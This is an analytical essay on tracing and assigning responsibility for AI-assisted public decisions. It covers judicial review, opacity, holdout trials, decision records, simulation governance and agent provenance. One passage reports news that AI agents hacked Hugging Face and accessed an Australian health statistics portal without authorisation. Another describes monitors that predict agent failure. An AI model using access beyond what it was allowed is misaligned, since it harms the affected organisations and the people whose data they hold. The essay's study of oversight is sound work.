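In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. The court can ask whether the body had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure, considered the factors it was required to and reasoned rationally. Nobody has to prove which households the new date harmed. If the decision was unlawful, the court can cancel it or order the city to decide again, but it does not normally award compensation.

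In 1983 the US Supreme Court reviewed a federal agency's decision to abandon a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". The agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, so the court required it to reconsider, and did not need to identify anyone whom an airbag would have saved.

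The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach to an AI system in the Bridges case (2020). It held that South Wales Police had breached its legal duty to consider equality by using facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. Ed Bridges, who brought the case, did not have to prove that it was. The court accepted that the manufacturer might have commercial reasons for keeping details secret, but held that this did not relieve the police of their duty.

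Under English law, officials must also take reasonable steps to obtain the information relevant to their decisions. This duty is harder to apply when an official relies on a summary. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal refused to treat a minister as knowing everything that civil servants knew. But if a briefing leaves out something the minister is legally required to consider, the decision may be unlawful. The city's decision would be vulnerable to legal challenge if the law required the official to consider the effect on household debt.

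A duty to give reasons makes such failures easier to find. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's own institutions to give reasons for their decisions. English law has no general duty to do so, although a statute or ordinary fairness often requires it. If the city had to explain why it chose the new date and mentioned only evictions, that would suggest nobody had considered debt. Saying that the model recommended the date would not explain why the official found the recommendation convincing.

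Time limits and causation could both prevent the household from getting a remedy through judicial review. In England, a claimant normally has to act promptly and within three months, and many of the defaults would happen later than that. An English court must also normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. The city could argue that an official who had read the full output would still have approved the date to prevent 1,000 evictions. In US federal courts, the claimant also needs an injury fairly traceable to the unlawful decision, though this is a weaker requirement than causation in negligence.

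### Whether opaque AI defeats these tests

Bathaee argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that much of this law may stop working when nobody can understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. Courts infer what people intended and foresaw from emails, testimony and assumptions about ordinary human behaviour. An opaque system's decisions come without an explanation, and its makers and users may be unable to foresee them, so the decisions are weak evidence of what those people intended.

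Bathaee's examples include laws against market manipulation, which require that a person intended to affect prices. A firm might instruct a trading system only to make a profit and not know that the system has found a way to manipulate prices. Other legal tests that depend on a person's reasons for acting also fail if those reasons lie inside a system that nobody can interpret.

He rejects two popular remedies. Transparency rules may be impossible for some systems to meet and could keep small companies out of the market. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, is meant to encourage precautions, but he thinks people cannot take precautions against effects they cannot foresee. He instead proposes a sliding scale. When AI only contributes to a human decision, the existing tests should still work to some extent. When it acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent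 it was, what limits people placed on it and how carefully they monitored it.

One reply is that causation is often hard to prove for reasons other than the model's opacity. Whether the new date caused a default depends on what the lenders and the household would have done under the old date. A complete explanation of the model's reasoning would not settle that, and the household would face the same difficulty if a human adviser had suggested the date. Foreseeability can also sometimes be shown without an explanation, because the forecast of 1,500 extra defaults was a warning regardless of how the model arrived at it.

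Courts also deal with human minds they cannot inspect. In L'Aquila the victims were dead, so judges combined testimony about their habits with generalisations about how people respond to reassurance. Bathaee could reply that judges have a lifetime of experience with people and almost none with AI systems. That is a good reply when a court asks why a system acted, but De Bernardinis's case depended on how people had responded to a message, and judges could ask the same about a message written by an AI system.

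Strict liability can also reduce harm in a way his objection does not address. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that it can make people do less of a dangerous activity even when they cannot make the activity safer. A company that had to pay for every harm might test a system longer, use it for fewer decisions or not release it at all, without knowing which mistakes the system would make. Europe's new product rules rely on both strict liability and disclosure, though manufacturers can still avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

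Bathaee's argument is more convincing for rules that require intent. If a trading system manipulates a market and nobody at the firm wanted or expected this, an investigator may explain every step and still find no one with the required intent. California's ban on the autonomy defence would not change that, because barring a defence does not establish intent.

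## Records and trials that keep an outcome traceable

Much of the evidence that a court or council would want about the payment date was easy to collect before the city moved the date and impossible to recover afterwards. An outcome can become untraceable because no one can establish what caused it, why the decision was made or who was behind the decision, and each of these gaps calls for a different precaution.

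### Holding some households back

The city could have preserved evidence of the causal link by introducing the new date in stages. It would have picked the first households at random and kept the rest on the old date, as a holdout group, until the results came in. The city could then have estimated the effect of the date from the difference between the groups' default rates, even if interest rates rose that year, because they would have risen for both groups.

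The groups must be large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for the difference. Statisticians usually plan for two kinds of error. With a significance level of 5%, a trial of a date that has no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to find one. With 80% power, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size its planners had in mind. Each group then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

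households, where p₀ and p₁ are the default rates under the old and new dates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 3.0% to 4.5%, this is 7.84 × 0.0721/0.000225, or about 2,500 households in each group.

Detecting small effects requires far larger groups, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. To detect a rise from 3.0% to 3.1%, each group would need about 464,000 households, and the city has only 100,000, though that rise would mean 100 extra defaults a year. Even with two groups of 50,000, the smallest rise the city could reliably detect is about 0.31 percentage points, or 310 defaults a year across the city.

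The trial also has to be large enough to detect the benefit. Detecting a fall in evictions from 4.0% to 3.0% requires about 5,300 households in each group. With only 2,500 per group, the city would have an 80% chance of detecting the extra defaults but slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the fall in evictions. It might then abandon a date it had good reason to keep.

Waiting for results also has a downside. If the city moved 5,300 households to the new date and waited a year, about 950 of the other 94,700 would lose homes they would have kept under the new date. But the city would avoid exposing the 94,700 to a change before knowing its effects.

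### When lenders respond to the whole city

These calculations are valid only if the date has the same effect in a trial as it does across the city. A small trial might miss the extra defaults because lenders would have little reason to change their terms for so few people. The city could instead move all but a few thousand people to the new date, but lenders might then offer their new terms to the holdout group as well. If this raised the group's default rate from 3.0% to 4.0%, the city would attribute 500 extra defaults to the new date instead of 1,500.

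A better design would randomise whole districts, so that lenders in some districts had many customers on the new date and lenders in others had none. People in the same district share a local economy, so their defaults are not independent, and the number of households in the trial has to increase by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of households in a district and ρ is the share of the variation in defaults that comes from differences between districts.

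Suppose the city has 50 districts of 2,000 households. If default rates typically differ between districts by half a percentage point, ρ is about 0.001 and the trial needs three times as many households, or at least four districts in each group. If they differ by 1.7 points, ρ is about 0.01 and the trial needs 21 times as many. That is more households than the city has, unless data from earlier years explained some of the differences. Randomising districts would not help if lenders set one price for the whole city.

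A trial large enough to establish that the new date does harm can still be too small to settle what any one household could prove in court. With 2,500 households in each group, about 75 would default under the old date and 113 under the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with such a result, would run from about 1.1 to 2.0. The minimum probability that the new date caused a particular default could therefore be from about 11% to 50%.

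Some interventions, such as plans for evacuating a crowd during an attack, cannot be tested in a randomized trial. Li, Das and Shirado (2025) consider experiments practically and ethically impossible in emergency planning. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, they worked with a university's emergency planning team and built a simulation of a campus gathering with 13,000 agents. The team used it to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures rather than to forecast results.

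After each major event, the team also writes an after-action report on what it decided and what worked or failed. These reports help people learn, but the team writes them knowing how the event turned out. A planner whose evacuation route became blocked may sincerely remember having more doubts about it than he had at the time.

### Recording the reason in advance

A decision record avoids this problem if the city stores it before anyone knows the outcome. It lists the options the city considered, the effects the model predicted for each, and who approved the choice. The table shows what an honest record of the payment-date decision might have contained if the model had scored 100 options, including two smaller payments a month.

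| Entry | Payment-date decision |
|---|---|
| Objective, and who set it | Fewer evictions, set by the head of the benefits department. Defaults have no weight. |
| Main options and predicted effects | Old date: no change. New date: 1,000 fewer evictions and 1,500 more defaults. Two payments a month: 600 fewer evictions and 200 more defaults. |
| Number of options scored | 100 |
| How the plan should work | Households have money when rent is due. Lenders are likely to change their terms. |
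| Model and evidence of its accuracy | Version, settings and input data stored. Nobody has tested its forecasts of evictions or defaults. |
| What the approver read | A summary that does not mention defaults |
| Approver and reason | The official, by name. The new date had the largest predicted fall in evictions. |
| Plan for checking the result | None |

The rejected options are worth storing because they show what the objective left out. If a default is *w* times as bad as an eviction, the new date scores 1,000 − 1,500*w* and two payments a month score 600 − 200*w*, so the second option is better whenever *w* is above 0.31. A council that saw only the winning option could criticise the extra defaults, but it would not know that the city had rejected a plan with far fewer of them.

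The number of options scored matters because the highest of many forecasts is likely to be too high. Keeping the record might also have prevented the mistake. An analyst who has to enter each option's predicted harms will find it harder to leave out 1,500 defaults, and an official who has to state what they read may decide to read more.

To guard against later changes, the city could deposit a cryptographic hash of the record with the audit office on the day of the decision. A hash is a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered it. This costs almost nothing, but a hash cannot establish that the entries were true or that the official had read them. A dishonest department could also deposit hashes of several records with different reasons and later produce the most convenient record, unless the audit office accepted only one hash for each decision.

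The larger drawbacks are the staff time required and the temptation to write defensively. An official who expects the record to appear in court may replace "we accept more defaults to prevent evictions" with "we considered all relevant factors". The input data may also include private details about households, so the city would have to restrict access to part of the record. Requiring specific numbers is the best protection against vague entries, but people will still disagree about which harms should have a number.

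### When the score was the only reason

A record can include an explanation of why an intervention should work only if someone had one. Suppose the official approved the new date just because it had the highest simulated score. The record would contain that score and perhaps the model's settings, but no explanation of why the city expected the plan to work. The official could ask a language model to explain the recommendation, but it might give a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what produced the score.

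Rerunning the stored model would show the council what the score depended on, but not what reasons the official had at the time. The city could approve a plan only if an official can explain in their own words how it should work and whom it might harm. This rule would exclude some plans that work for reasons nobody understands. That seems reasonable for a change that affects 100,000 households, at least until a trial has confirmed that the plan works.

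Another approach limits how much of the decision the model makes. In *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026), a language model assesses people's needs and fixed formulas turn its assessment into policy. Every seven days in a simulated care home with 30 residents, the model scored how urgently the loneliest residents needed social events or home visits. If the average score for visits was above 0.75, the formulas made slightly more residents eligible and raised the chance of a visit by five percentage points, up to a set maximum. An auditor could trace each change to a score and a rule.

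After 200 simulated days, average loneliness was 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.687 when the model set the policy directly. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a policy can be open to audit without performing worse. The evidence for this is weak. In all four test runs, the formulas raised home visits to the maximum, and the score counted loneliness but not the cost of visits. The fixed policy used for comparison kept visits lower throughout, and one with maximum visits from the first day might have done just as well. The researchers also chose the thresholds themselves and had no data from a real care home.

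The design is still attractive for a public body, because a council can debate a rule before anyone applies it. The city might let a model estimate how many households were short of rent money and use a published rule to determine how far the payment date could move. But an auditor could check only that officials had applied the rule to the model's estimate. If the estimate was wrong, the policy would be based on a mistake even though the city had documented how it was chosen.

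### Names along the chain

To keep each intervention traceable to people, a city can require a named person to approve it. The approver also needs enough time to examine the plan and enough authority to refuse it, which can be expensive to provide. An approver without that time and authority takes the blame, while whoever designed the process stays hidden. The record therefore also has to name the people who made the earlier choices.

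Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that governments should meet three conditions before they rely on simulated populations:

1. They should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. The historical data behind a simulation may reflect discrimination, and an official report can turn that pattern into an apparent fact. If nobody can check the simulation against what members of a group report about their own lives, the policy record should state prominently that it does not apply to them.
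2. They should not simulate people without their participation. The people affected should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and should be able to contest the interpretation before it influences policy.
3. They should not simulate without accountability. The official record should name whoever made each important choice, someone other than the commissioning party should control validation, and affected people should have a formal way to challenge the simulation and its use.

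The third condition bears most directly on tracing. Luo and colleagues point out that discrimination law requires a decision attributable to an identifiable actor. The choices of scenario and outcome are usually no longer visible by the time a simulation's results reach a legislature or an agency. They also ask developers to publish and keep updating reports on who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, who should interpret the results, and where earlier uses succeeded or failed. If the payment-date model's vendor had published such a report, the city might have learned that other clients' summaries had also left out side effects.

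Luo and colleagues' position paper does not test whether their conditions improve decisions. The second condition has an obvious benefit for the city, since households that borrow before payday could have warned officials about the lenders. Participants might be less help with other errors, because nobody can tell from experience whether defaults in a city will rise by half a percentage point. Yet Luo and colleagues would treat any disagreement between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. The lenders are also part of the simulated population, and seeing the results in advance could help them plan more profitable terms.

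A named person also has to receive the relevant information. In OpenAI's account, summarised in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the core of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began on 8 July 2026, and 12 days later the company found evidence that its agents were responsible. An OpenAI agent also gained access to an Australian health statistics portal on 18 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the company became aware of this in August and informed the agency on 10 September.

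Services Australia had already appointed a general manager as its accountable official for AI, according to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. That official oversees the agency's own high-risk uses of AI, which is a different job from detecting AI agents run by others. OpenAI's warning went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports the prime minister as saying that investigators will also examine why government systems failed to detect the access.

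### Provenance for AI agents

AI agents take many steps with little supervision, so a record of one approval may omit most of what matters. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the whole process and linking each component to the person or company behind it. This record, called provenance, shows how an outcome came about and what each party contributed. Hu and colleagues want systems to produce it continuously, so that someone can intervene before harm occurs.

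One framework defines a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given everything that happened, minus its probability if that party's decisions had been removed or made neutral. A party is responsible in proportion to this contribution, but only if a reasonably informed person in its position could have foreseen the harm. Institutions bear the remaining responsibility if they could have closed the gap, for example through monitoring or compensation, and failed to. If no institution could have prevented the harm, no one is responsible for the remainder, even though the framework also requires the shares to add up to 1.

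Hu and colleagues trained monitors to read the steps an agent had taken so far and predict whether it would soon fail. In preliminary experiments on four benchmarks, the monitors did substantially better than chance and better than a language model without special training. One version sorted the steps into states that a person could inspect. In a benchmark of tasks on websites, an agent that returned to the home page early received a risk score of 0.857, whereas one that typed a search suited to its task received 0.038.

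These results suggest that a monitor could warn people in time to stop an agent. The monitors learned which steps tend to precede failure, but a step can precede failure without causing it, so the results do not measure causal contributions. In one example, Hu and colleagues attribute an unsuitable search to the developer of the agent's search skill, based on their own reading of the steps. They did not test this by replacing the skill and observing whether the agent then succeeded. The failures were uncompleted tasks, not harm to people.

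More detailed logs would help an investigator reconstruct how the city's model selected the new date and what it passed to the official. But lenders and households acted outside the system, so no log of the model's steps could show why anyone defaulted. Logging also costs money. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it favours large companies and may delay useful systems, but reply that the real obstacle to adoption is a lack of trust. Even if they are right, a small developer has to pay for the records before it gains customers' trust.

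### Deciding in advance who pays

Since some harms will remain untraceable, a government could decide beforehand who pays for them. Strict liability would make the city or the vendor pay without proof of fault, so nobody would need to establish what the official knew. A household would still have to prove that the new date caused its default, which is the hardest part of its claim. Liability insurance has the same limit, because the insurer pays only when the city is liable. But an insurer might demand a trial or a decision record before setting a price.

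A compensation fund can also relax the requirement to prove causation. The United States created one for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose pays for it. If a listed injury appears within a set time after a vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise.

The city could similarly compensate any household that took out a new loan within six months of the change and defaulted within a year. Staff could check eligibility in minutes, but some households that qualified would have defaulted anyway, and some households harmed by the change would not qualify.

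A fund still has to decide how much to pay. If it covers all 4,500 defaults in full, it pays three times the cost of the 1,500 extra ones. It could avoid this by paying one third of the cost of each default, but calculating that fraction requires knowing that 3.0% would have defaulted under the old date. The fund therefore needs something like a holdout group to set its payments accurately, though it does not need to trace any particular default.

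Charging the city for the harm may also deter useful measures. Suppose an eviction costs a household $6,000 and a default costs it $3,000. The new date then saves households $6 million in evictions and costs them $4.5 million in defaults, a net benefit of $1.5 million. A department that must pay the $4.5 million from its own budget and receives nothing for the evictions it prevents will keep the old date. The government could avoid this by paying claims from general taxation, but the department would then have less reason to look for a plan with fewer defaults. The government could also credit the department for the evictions it prevents, but measuring them again requires a trial.

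A household that receives $1,000 may still want to know whether the city foresaw the risk and why nobody warned it about the loans. If claims are settled quickly and privately, the council may never learn that the problem was a warning missing from the summary, and the next summary may leave one out too. The fund could publish the decision record whenever it starts paying claims for an intervention. Households would then get an explanation along with the money, without having to prove that the new date caused their default.
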